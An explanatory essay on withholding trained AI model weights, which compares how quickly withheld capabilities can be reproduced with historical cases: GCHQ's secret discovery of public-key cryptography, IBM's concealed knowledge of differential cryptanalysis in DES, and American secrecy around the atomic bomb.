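# Withholding Trained AI Models When Their Capability Can Be Reproduced

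## Ideas, designs and trained models as things to keep secret

A modern AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. The program turns a photograph or a paragraph into numbers, then multiplies and adds these with the weights to produce a label for the photograph or a next word for the paragraph. Anyone who has both the weights and the code can run, copy and modify the model, but the code alone is not enough. Shevlane writes in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, that "the best description of the model is the model itself".

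Developers of a trained model have to decide who gets its weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on machines that its developer or the developer's partners control, and everyone else uses it through a website or a paid service. Publishing used to be normal. Shevlane describes a research field whose members expected one another to put their software online with the paper, so that others could check the results and build on them. OpenAI departed from that practice in 2019, when it released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, starting with the weaker versions. Developers who withhold a model on safety grounds usually argue that the delay should slow harmful use and give defenders time to prepare, as Commey (2026) explains in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. The length of the delay depends on what other people would have to do to get the same capability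 themselves.

### Where the weights come from

Training starts from random numbers. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) documents one run in enough detail to follow. The model, built at the company Gensyn, is a small language model with 1.61 billion weights. The team drew the starting weights at random from a bell curve centred on zero, then fed the model text in batches of three to nine million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For each batch, the training program predicts every next token, measures the error, works out which direction of change in each weight would have reduced it, and moves each weight a little that way. The team ran this step 80,957 times on 400 billion tokens, using 48 Nvidia H100 chips over 29.5 days. A standard measure of error on text outside the training set fell from 6.59 to 2.58.

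To train a comparable model, another team would need to know the recipe, which consists of the architecture (how the layers of the network fit together), the data, the training method and the scale. The recipe for Open-1B fills a few pages and includes 24 layers, four public collections of text and code, and a schedule for how large the adjustments to the weights should be. It does not contain the weights themselves, and there is no known formula for calculating them from the recipe. Each adjustment depends on the values left by the previous one, so the only way to find the final weights is to carry out the training. That takes training compute, the arithmetic done during training, which developers count in operations (FLOP).

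### Two classifiers from one recipe

Image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, are small enough for researchers to train by the thousand, so they make it easy to see how much of a weights file is due to chance. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained one on a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories. They then trained it again on the same data in the same order, changing only one starting weight by the smallest step the computer could store, such as from -0.0066514308 to -0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, one network labelled 41.27% of the test pictures correctly and the other 30.85%. By the end of training they scored 90.0% and 90.12%, but their weights were quite different. In the paper's larger experiments, which varied the starting weights or the order of the data, pairs of finished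 networks disagreed on between 10.5% and 10.7% of the pictures.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, ran a better recipe for the same task 60,000 times, changing only the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 points, but such advantages barely carried over to new pictures. When Jordan split the test pictures into halves, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The networks still differed on individual pictures. About 36% of them recognised test picture 776, and 61% recognised picture 796. So a stranger who ran Jordan's recipe could count on a classifier about as good as any of the 60,000, but would have no realistic chance of producing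 the same file as any of them.

Even using the same random seed does not guarantee identical weights, because computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 does the same. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010, so the order of addition can change the result. Training involves an enormous number of long sums, which graphics chips split across thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips combine the pieces in different orders. This is why, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, someone who follows a published recipe exactly still ends up with somewhat different weights.

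Training can be made exactly reproducible. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the seed (42), the order of the data and the order of every addition, so that anyone can replay a step of their run on different hardware and get the same result to the last bit. The run cost about five times as much as one with ordinary optimised software. Partly for that reason, they used a tenth of the text that went into a comparable model, OLMo 2 1B, and their model scored lower on tests. The cost may come down: *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a far larger Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end. To recompute a withheld model, a rival would still need the exact data, their order, the seed and the software, which together determine the model, and would have to pay for the whole computation again.

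The order of the units in a layer is also arbitrary. *Model Merging* (2026), a survey of ways to combine networks, explains that units can swap places, taking their connections with them, without changing what the network does. Ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders, and the layers of Open-1B have thousands of units. Two model files can therefore look unrelated when compared number by number, yet produce identical answers.

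Language models, the kind that developers most often argue about withholding, follow the classifiers' pattern less closely. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was consistent across seeds except in two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, where the training error had spiked. Agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that next-word predictions in the same family of models grew more alike late in training for the larger models but never did for the smallest. For rare words, the predictions ended up further apart than at the start.

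Average scores can vary little between runs, as when three runs of one recipe in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights whose accuracy varied greatly on several tests, even with the order of the data held fixed. A team that repeats a recipe will probably get a similar model overall, with some scatter on particular tests and many different individual answers. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and repeating the experiment at the size of a leading model would cost as much as training several of them.

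Runs of the same recipe share a capability, which is the ability to do a stated kind of task at a stated level, whatever the model's weights. Labelling 90% of those test photographs correctly is a capability. The two networks that differed by one bit at the start both have it, and so do countless other files of weights.

### Four kinds of secret

Quist (1993), in *Security Classification of Information*, a manual by a classification officer at Oak Ridge for the US Department of Energy, draws a similar distinction between two types of official secrets. In the chapter *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, a subjective secret is something a government has decided, such as the date of an invasion. Nobody can discover it by research, so an adversary must steal it or wait for a leak. An objective secret is something other people can find out, such as the number of neutrons that a splitting uranium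 nucleus gives off. The chapter cites the physicist L. N. Ridenour, who told a Senate committee in 1946 that keeping secret a number you have thought of is quite unlike keeping secret the critical mass of uranium-235. Ridenour said that someone who keeps the critical mass secret is telling others that "you must find it out for yourself, without my help".

Quist also counts weapon designs as objective secrets, though a design is not a fact of nature and several designs may solve the same problem. Materials and industrial skill are different because secrecy does little to protect them, so governments use export controls instead. Adding trained models makes four things a holder might withhold, and each leaves a rival with different work to do.

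| What the holder withholds | Example | What a rival must do to get it independently | What a thief gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact or idea | The critical mass of uranium-235 | Think, and often experiment | The answer |
| A design or recipe | The plan of a weapon; the data and method behind a model | Engineer, trying variants until one works | A plan that still needs carrying out |
| A physical material | Enriched uranium | Produce it, with plant and raw material | The quantity taken and no more |
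| A trained model | A file of weights | Spend training compute on a recipe that works | A working model, and as many copies as the thief likes |

A particular file of weights is arbitrary in the way an invasion date is, because no one could discover it by investigating nature. The two have little else in common. A spy can pass on an invasion date in a few words, the generals can change it the night before, and keeping it secret is pointless once the landing begins. Weights are bulky, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that those of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, need 810 gigabytes of chip memory in their original precision. No one can read weights, and a thief does not need to. The owner cannot change a leaked copy, which keeps working for as long as someone has the machines to run it.

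People can have the weights of large models and still lack the hardware to use them. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running that one model at its full input length takes twelve H100 chips, which cost about $300,000 before servers and electricity.

### The file and the capability

Keeping the file secret stops other people from running those weights, but it keeps the capability scarce only until someone else can supply it. In this respect, the capability is more like the critical mass than the invasion date. General Leslie Groves, who directed the wartime atomic bomb project, told a House committee in 1945 that other nations could solve the project's engineering problems with enough money, labour and time. *Subjective and Objective Secrets* reprints his testimony, in which he called it "merely a case of relative speed".

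How quickly an AI model can be reproduced depends heavily on money. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) put the cost of creating the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars and noted that using a finished one is vastly cheaper. Withholding a model matters most for the many people who could afford to run it but not to train it. Under the paper's definition, a developer reproduces a model by producing another that performs at least as well. That test is often stricter than the situation requires, because someone who wants to fill a forum with plausible comments can manage with a model well below the best.

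The more useful notion is an adequate substitute, meaning another model that is good enough for a given actor's purpose in place of the withheld one. Commey ties it to a particular actor, capability and period of time. For instance, a model may be an adequate substitute for finding software vulnerabilities but no substitute for breaking into a network unaided or getting patches installed. An actor without the chips to run a model does not yet have a substitute, even if it has a copy.

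An actor denied access to a model can get an adequate substitute in five ways. Anderljung and colleagues list early cases that include an example of each.

- Independent training, from a published recipe or one the actor works out alone. Google's DeepMind had Gopher, a language model that beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on a wide range of tests, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.
- A rival's release. In November 2022 an outside group published OpenFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins about as well as DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, announced two years earlier.
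- Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Stanford researchers used sample answers from an OpenAI model to build Alpaca, an imitation of ChatGPT, for less than $600.
- Leak or theft. Meta gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA model on application in February 2023, and within a week some users had posted them on the open internet.
- The developer's own later release. Nvidia described StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces, in December 2018 and published it two months afterwards.

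The routes build on one another. Once the OpenFold group had trained its model, everyone else only had to download it. Alpaca's makers started from LLaMA's weights and trained them further on the distilled answers. Commey also counts access bought through intermediaries, but this is a little different because the buyer uses the withheld model itself and loses access when the developer closes the account.

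For any one actor, the delay ends when the earliest of these routes opens. A state agency or a rich competitor may have all five to choose from, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have to wait for somebody to publish weights. Commey concludes that withholding can delay defenders longer than the sophisticated attackers it is aimed at. But attackers without money or skill are often slow to find a substitute too, and a developer may care mostly about delaying them.

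The withholding of a model should be judged by whom it delayed, from doing what, and for how long. The answer can change a good deal depending on the actor and even the date chosen. Measured by announcements, DeepMind was nineteen months behind GPT-3, because it announced Gopher in December 2021. The model's documentation suggests that DeepMind had Gopher by December 2020, which would make the delay seven months. Neither figure applies to a university group that could not have paid for a training run of that size.

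## Public-key cryptography: a secret idea discovered twice

Public-key cryptography is an unusually clean example of a secret that consists only of an idea, with no plant, material or file of weights attached. Cryptographers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked it out in the early 1970s, and the agency kept their papers classified. American academics who knew nothing of this had found the same ideas by 1977. GCHQ later released the originals, so we can compare dated documents from both sides to see how long the secret lasted.

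A key is a number that controls how a cipher scrambles a message. Sender and recipient used to need the same secret key before they could communicate securely, and somebody had to deliver it by a safe route. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, pointed out that n users form (n² − n)/2 pairs who might want to talk privately. A network of 1,000 people would therefore need 499,500 keys. In a public-key system, each person has two keys. Anyone can look up the first in a directory and use it to scramble a message to its owner. Only the second key, which the owner never sends to anyone, can unscramble it.

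### How GCHQ found it

In 1969, the British military asked James Ellis of GCHQ to look into the cost of delivering keys, according to Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999), a popular history that draws on interviews with the people involved. Ellis had assumed, like everyone else, that secure messages required a shared secret. He recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that there was no incentive to look for "something so clearly impossible". A wartime report from the Bell telephone company changed his mind. It proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it, which he could do because he knew exactly what he had added. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, though the two callers had agreed on nothing beforehand.

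Ellis (1970), in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, then showed that written messages could in principle work the same way. He imagined three enormous look-up tables that anyone, including the enemy, could own. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender uses that result with the second table to scramble the message. The recipient unscrambles it with the third table and the original random number. If the tables are large and disorderly enough, an eavesdropper can only search them entry by entry, which for a 100-bit message means up to 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. Nobody could build such tables, so Ellis asked colleagues who knew more mathematics to find a practical version.

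They failed for more than three years. In September 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had specialised in number theory, joined the agency. About six weeks later his mentor mentioned Ellis's problem to him as a curiosity, and Cocks told Singh that solving it took "no more than half an hour". *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), dated 20 November, gives the complete solution in about a page.

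Malcolm Williamson, a school friend of Cocks who had also joined GCHQ, tried to prove that the method could not work and came up with a different one. The new method resembles sending a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it, the recipient adds a second lock and returns it, the sender removes the first lock and posts the box again, and the recipient removes the second. In *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, Williamson (1974) replaced the padlocks with powers of numbers, which the two people can apply and undo in any order.

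### The whole secret in small numbers

Outside GCHQ, Cocks's method is known as RSA, after Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT. Their version, which is slightly easier to understand, works as follows with the prime numbers 3 and 11.

1. The recipient multiplies the primes to get 33, then subtracts one from each and multiplies again: 2 × 10 = 20.
2. The recipient picks a public exponent that shares no factor with 20, such as 3, and looks for a secret exponent that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. The number 7 will do, because 3 × 7 = 21.
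3. The recipient publishes 33 and 3, and keeps 7 and the two primes secret.
4. A sender whose message is the number 4 works out 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
5. The recipient works out 31⁷ = 27,512,614,111 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message.

The last step works because of a theorem of Fermat and Euler. If a number shares no factor with 33, its twentieth power leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 33, so its twenty-first power leaves the same remainder as the number itself. Raising 4 to the power 3 and then to the power 7 gives its twenty-first power, which therefore leaves a remainder of 4.

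An eavesdropper sees 33, 3 and 31. To calculate the secret 7 she needs the 20, and to get that she has to factor 33 into its primes. This is easy for 33. For a 200-digit number, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman estimated in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* that it would take 3.8 billion years with the fastest method they knew, at a million steps a second. A computer can multiply the two primes together in almost no time.

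In Cocks's method, the sender raises the message to the power of the published number itself. In this example that gives 4³³, which also leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33, a coincidence of using such small primes. The recipient decodes with the two primes separately and combines the results. Ellis described the method as a special case of RSA and called the differences superficial.

Anyone who thinks of this method can check its arithmetic with a pencil, whereas confirming a secret nuclear finding usually takes a laboratory. Its security is harder to check. No one had proved that factoring large numbers must be slow, so Rivest and colleagues challenged readers to break the system and advised using it only after it had withstood attack for long enough. A classified method gets far fewer such tests. Williamson came to doubt the whole theory because he had no proof that his own scheme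 was secure.

### Finding it again

Ralph Merkle was probably the first outsider to discover the idea. As a Berkeley undergraduate in autumn 1974, he proposed a version of it as a project for a computer security course, and the lecturer rejected it, as he recounts in *Public-Key Cryptography*. He recalled in his talk *The development of Public Key Cryptography* that the problem had no terminology and that talking to people about it caused confusion. A journal editor, Graham (1975), rejected his paper on the advice of an "experienced cryptography expert", but the journal eventually published it in April 1978 as *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels*. Merkle's scheme was also clumsy, because the two parties had to exchange many possible keys and an eavesdropper's work grew only as the square of theirs.

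Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford were working on the same problem from a different direction. Businesses were starting to communicate through computer networks, and couriers could not deliver keys to all of them. A journal received their paper on 3 June 1976 and published it that November. They described the concept of a public-key system but wrote that how to build one was "still largely open". They also gave a working method for two strangers to agree on a key over a tapped line.

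Suppose everyone knows the numbers 2 and 11. One person secretly picks 3 and sends 2³ = 8. The other picks 4, works out 2⁴ = 16 and sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 5. The first person then calculates 5³ = 125 and the second 8⁴ = 4,096. Both results leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, so the two people now share the number 4, which neither of them sent. With large numbers, an eavesdropper has no known quick way to work out the shared number from the ones sent.

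Williamson (1976) described the same key exchange in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, dated 10 August 1976, two months after the journal received the Stanford manuscript. Ellis insisted that Williamson had thought of it much earlier, and Williamson attributed the delay partly to his doubts about the theory. GCHQ's claim to have had key exchange first therefore relies on recollection, while dated papers support its claims to the general concept and RSA.

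Rivest and colleagues submitted their paper on 4 April 1977. They wrote that Diffie and Hellman's article had motivated them because it presented the concept without a practical system. Their method was essentially the same as Cocks's, and Diffie and Hellman's exchange matched Williamson's except for a restriction on one of the numbers. A second team that discovers RSA has the same complete method and can give it to everyone by publishing a few pages, whereas repeating a model's training recipe yields different weights.

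GCHQ stayed silent for another twenty years. Williamson wanted to go public in 1976 to block a patent application by Diffie and Hellman, but senior managers overruled him. Ellis does not say how long the agency expected to stay ahead, but he writes that cryptographers normally reveal a secret only when keeping it clearly brings no further benefit. His history was on the agency's website by 16 December 1997, when Blaze (1997) alerted a mailing list of cryptographers in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*. Cocks spoke publicly about the work two days later, but Ellis had died the month before.

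An intelligence agency's claim to have made a discovery first deserves some suspicion, but there is evidence for this one. Diffie heard a rumour and visited Ellis in 1982. Singh reports that Ellis, pressed on how he had invented public-key cryptography, eventually said "you people did much more with it than we did". The US National Security Agency (NSA) has also released an internal paper that Ellis wrote in December 1977. A passage quoted on Cryptography Stack Exchange describes the technique as only then reaching the stage of possible applications. Times Higher Education reported in *Going to war over prime numbers* that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

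That 1977 paper also suggests that GCHQ got little practical use out of its lead, because computers were too slow. Williamson guessed that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. Secrecy presumably had some value in keeping the method from foreign governments until the MIT paper came out.

### An attack that stayed secret for longer

IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the US government adopted it for civilian use in 1977. DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes in part of the key and passes the result through eight small look-up tables called S-boxes. IBM published the whole cipher but did not explain how it had chosen the tables. Many outsiders suspected that the tables hid a trap door, a deliberate weakness that would let someone who knew about it read the messages.

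Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained the choice in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The IBM team had known by 1974 of a powerful way to break ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack and weakened an American advantage over other countries.

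The attack uses pairs of messages. Mixing in a key flips the same bits in both messages, so an attacker who does not know the key still knows the difference between them. For example, 1010 and 0110 differ in their first two places, and the key 0011 turns them into 1001 and 0101, which still differ in the first two places. The S-boxes change the difference, but unevenly. In the first DES S-box, 32 pairs of inputs have the difference 110100. If the S-box spread them evenly, each of the sixteen possible output differences would occur twice. Instead, one occurs eight times and eight others never occur. An attacker can work out which keys fit by following likely differences through the rounds, using a great many pairs. One of IBM's design rules capped any output difference at eight of the 32 pairs.

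Outsiders arrived at differential cryptanalysis in stages. Bert Den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 to break FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on a newer version. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) then applied it to DES. The attack broke an eight-round version in under two minutes, but on the full sixteen rounds it took slightly more work than trying every key.

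Coppersmith acknowledged that he was defending his own work, but Biham and Shamir had already found the best evidence for his account. When they reordered the eight tables, breaking the full cipher took about 4,000 times less work, and with random tables it was very easy. The designers seem unlikely to have chosen such good tables by luck.

### Why the delays differed

The table below dates the open work from submission or, for differential cryptanalysis, from Biham and Shamir's paper.

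| Idea | In secret | In the open | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure messages need no shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest and colleagues, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | None on paper |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, July 1990 | About 16 years |

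Counting Merkle's course proposal would shorten the first delay to under five years, and counting Den Boer's partial discovery would shorten the last, for differential cryptanalysis, to about fourteen. Differential cryptanalysis would still have taken far longer to rediscover. Money does not explain the difference, because Biham and Shamir worked on a personal computer and Cocks needed even less equipment.

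A shortage of cryptographers probably slowed both discoveries. Diffie and Hellman complained that a "nearly total government monopoly" had discouraged outsiders from the field. But more people were probably studying DES in the 1980s than had been thinking about key delivery in 1974. Biham and Shamir describe an extensive literature of attempts to break DES, none of which had cut the work to less than half that of trying every key.

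The people studying DES had less idea what to look for, though, because they did not know that a general attack on such ciphers existed. The key delivery problem was obvious to anyone who tried to secure a large network, and Ellis, Merkle and the Stanford pair each ran into it separately. The unexplained tables in DES were a clue, but the suspicion of a trap door led people to look for a hidden weakness instead. The attack was also hard to discover by studying DES, because the designers had strengthened the cipher against it. This may be why some of the ideas first surfaced in work on FEAL.

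Knowing that an answer exists can greatly speed up the search for it. Rivest and colleagues submitted RSA five months after Diffie and Hellman's paper appeared. Ellis's report gave his colleagues the same hint in 1970, but they took almost four years to find an answer because only the few people with access to the report could try. Cocks found it on the day he heard the question. A secret of this kind is therefore likely to last longest when few people with the right training are looking and none of them has been told that an answer exists.

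These delays may well be shorter than those for secret ideas in general. Historians can date a rediscovery only after outsiders have made it and the original holder has disclosed its earlier work, and by Ellis's rule an agency has little reason to disclose an idea that nobody else has found.

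## The atomic bomb: what secret physics and secret designs delayed

GCHQ's cryptographers had only ideas to protect. An atomic bomb requires knowledge of physics, a design and very rare material, and the United States tried to keep all three from its rivals. The rivals obtained them at different dates, so historians can estimate roughly how long each kind of secrecy delayed them.

When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split and release energy, a process called fission. If it also releases more than one neutron, those neutrons can split more nuclei and start a chain reaction. A reactor keeps the chain reaction at a steady rate, while a bomb lets it accelerate. The first bombs used either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, or plutonium, an element that reactors make from the rest.

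### The physicists' own censorship

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Germany in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933 and wanted his colleagues to stop publishing anything that might help Germany build a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs his campaign from letters, cables and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when he first heard the idea. By mid-March 1939, Fermi's and Szilard's groups had found that fission releases neutrons, and German troops had just occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he asked the *Physical Review* to hold the papers.

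Szilard proposed that physicists keep submitting papers and that journals delay printing them, so that nobody would lose credit for a discovery. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British and American physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris did not. Joliot believed in open science and needed published results to attract money for nuclear power. His group also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with loose ties to Columbia. They had probably seen a mistaken news report that Americans had already announced their main result. On 7 April they sent *Nature* an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and the journal printed it two weeks later. Physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and Weart credits the French paper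 with prompting official research in both countries.

Szilard had more success in 1940. He held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new element capable of fission, which turned out to be plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists reported the first step towards making that element without noticing the connection, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks his committee was deciding what American physicists could publish on the subject, without any government involvement.

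The halt in publication also revealed information. According to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics, concluded that there must be a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. Spies' reports reached Moscow at around the same time, so it is hard to say how much his letter mattered.

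### The graphite measurement

One withheld result concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and the main candidates were graphite and heavy water, a rare form of water. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked them not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, who oversaw the group, eventually sided with Szilard.

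In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite from the firm Siemens and concluded that carbon absorbed far too many neutrons. German physicists gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German project, later blamed Bothe's experiment for this choice. Weart therefore thinks publishing Fermi's figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

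Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject most of this story after translating the German reports and simulating Bothe's experiment. They found that Bothe had measured his Siemens graphite reasonably well. He overstated its absorption by about a fifth because he relied on an inaccurate American figure from 1935, which Fermi was using too. The graphite was unsuitable because it contained more neutron-absorbing impurities than any of the American graphites Fermi tested. Bothe mistakenly blamed the carbon instead of the impurities, but another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified the impurities within months. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurities and judged that nobody could make purer carbon in practice.

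The Germans were also short of raw material. Siemens had made its best graphite from American petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and the imports stopped in January 1940. Other kinds of coke were very scarce because steelmakers needed them. The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too, before they learned in the winter of 1941–42 that a Pennsylvania oil company produced an unusually pure coke. They then used the highest wartime priority to take over a large manufacturer's production.

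Fermi's figure would have been useful to the Germans in 1940 because it would have shown that their graphite was at fault. There is a little evidence that they could have acted on it. A Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. A reactor would have needed hundreds of tons, though, and Park and colleagues make a good case that Germany could not have produced that much. Keeping the figure secret probably prolonged the Germans' confusion by a few months at most.

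### After Hiroshima

Holloway described the Soviet project in a 2018 interview, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *David Holloway's Interview*. In October 1941, a spy sent Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Moscow did nothing at first, because the German army was approaching the city and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin approved a research project in September 1942, but it remained small. Holloway estimates that no more than about 1,000 people were working on it in early 1945, and in May its leaders asked for only 400 more.

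On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), drawing on Holloway's book, recounts that he told the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like". By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme. Soviet physicists knew before Hiroshima that a bomb might work. In 1941 two of them calculated how much uranium-235 it would take, building on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in England, had published the year before. But the government would not pay for a huge industrial programme until it had seen one succeed.

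In August 1945 the United States also published a good deal of the outline in an official history by the physicist Henry Smyth, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, which omitted the design of the bomb but explained how the project had developed. Smyth listed the questions that had determined the early work: whether a chain reaction was possible, whether anyone could separate uranium-235 on a large scale, and whether materials would be pure and plentiful enough. By then the bombs had made the answers fairly obvious. The Smyth Report also described the combination of graphite and uranium on which Fermi and Szilard had worked in 1940. Their silence was meant to hide this route, which had stayed out of print for about five years.

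The New York Review of Books lists Smyth's book among the sources that helped Soviet scientists choose between approaches. They could avoid some dead ends, but they still had to build the plants.

### What the spies saved

Several people at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, spied for the Soviet Union. A Los Alamos article, *Oscar Seborer*, names Theodore Hall, Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass. Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, supplied the most valuable material, including a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Kurchatov and his chief designer, Yulii Khariton, decided to copy it because they were under pressure to work quickly.

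Copying the design took a lot of work. Khariton's team checked everything independently because they could not be sure Fuchs was reliable. Most of the scientists did not know the project had stolen information. Kurchatov steered them towards the right problems with suggestions at meetings, and they credited him with remarkable intuition.

Holloway estimates that without espionage the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, instead of in August 1949. The National Security Archive, a group at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents, estimates that espionage saved "a year or two". Both estimates are historians' judgements about something that did not happen. Holloway bases his partly on the strength of Soviet physics before the war and on the hydrogen bomb, which Soviet scientists later developed without much help from spies.

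If Fuchs delivered the design in June 1945, the Soviet Union had it for more than four years before testing a bomb. Kurchatov had aimed for 1947. The main obstacle was material. In August 1945 Soviet planners did not know where they would get enough uranium. Khariton had recently found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov believed this find had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That reactor started in December 1946, four years after Fermi's. The reactor that made plutonium for the bomb started in June 1948, fourteen months before the test. Soviet plants did not produce highly enriched uranium until 1951.

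Espionage could save a year or more even though everyone was waiting for plutonium, partly because Fuchs had described how plutonium behaves. Soviet physicists had no samples, so they could not have measured this themselves. With his information, they could design the bomb while others were still building the reactor. Without it, they would have had to make plutonium before discovering that it needed a different design.

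Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that General Groves, who directed the American wartime project, had also secretly secured 97% of the world's known uranium supply, most of it from the Belgian Congo. Gordin thinks this slowed the Soviet project significantly. It did not stop the project, because uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it.

### How long the Americans expected to be alone

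The Franck Report, written by a group of American project scientists in June 1945, warned that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for no more than "a few years" (quoted in Muth, *Open-Source Nukes*). Other forecasts were more specific. The table compares forecasts from 1945 and 1946 with the Soviet test of 29 August 1949, which came four years and six weeks after the first American test.

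| Forecaster | Forecast for a Soviet bomb | Implied date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace | 1952–1955 | 3 to 6 years too late |
| Groves, October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1950–1965 | 1 to 16 years too late |
| Szilard, October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years | 1951 | About 2 years too late |
| Groves, November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if done in secret | 1960–1965 | 11 to 16 years too late |
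| Senator Arthur Vandenberg, December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years | Late 1947 | Almost 2 years too early |
| Physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, 1946 | 5 years | 1951 | About 2 years too late |
| US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 1950–1953 | Up to 4 years too late |

Gordin, who collected most of these estimates, points out that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer ones. Groves knew how hard the industrial work had been and how little uranium was left for anyone else. He was right that these obstacles would slow the Soviet Union down most, but he did not expect Stalin to force a ruined country to put the bomb ahead of everything else. He also seems to have ignored the spies, though he knew more about them than almost anyone. The physicists' estimates were closer, but mostly because they thought the physics was the hard part.

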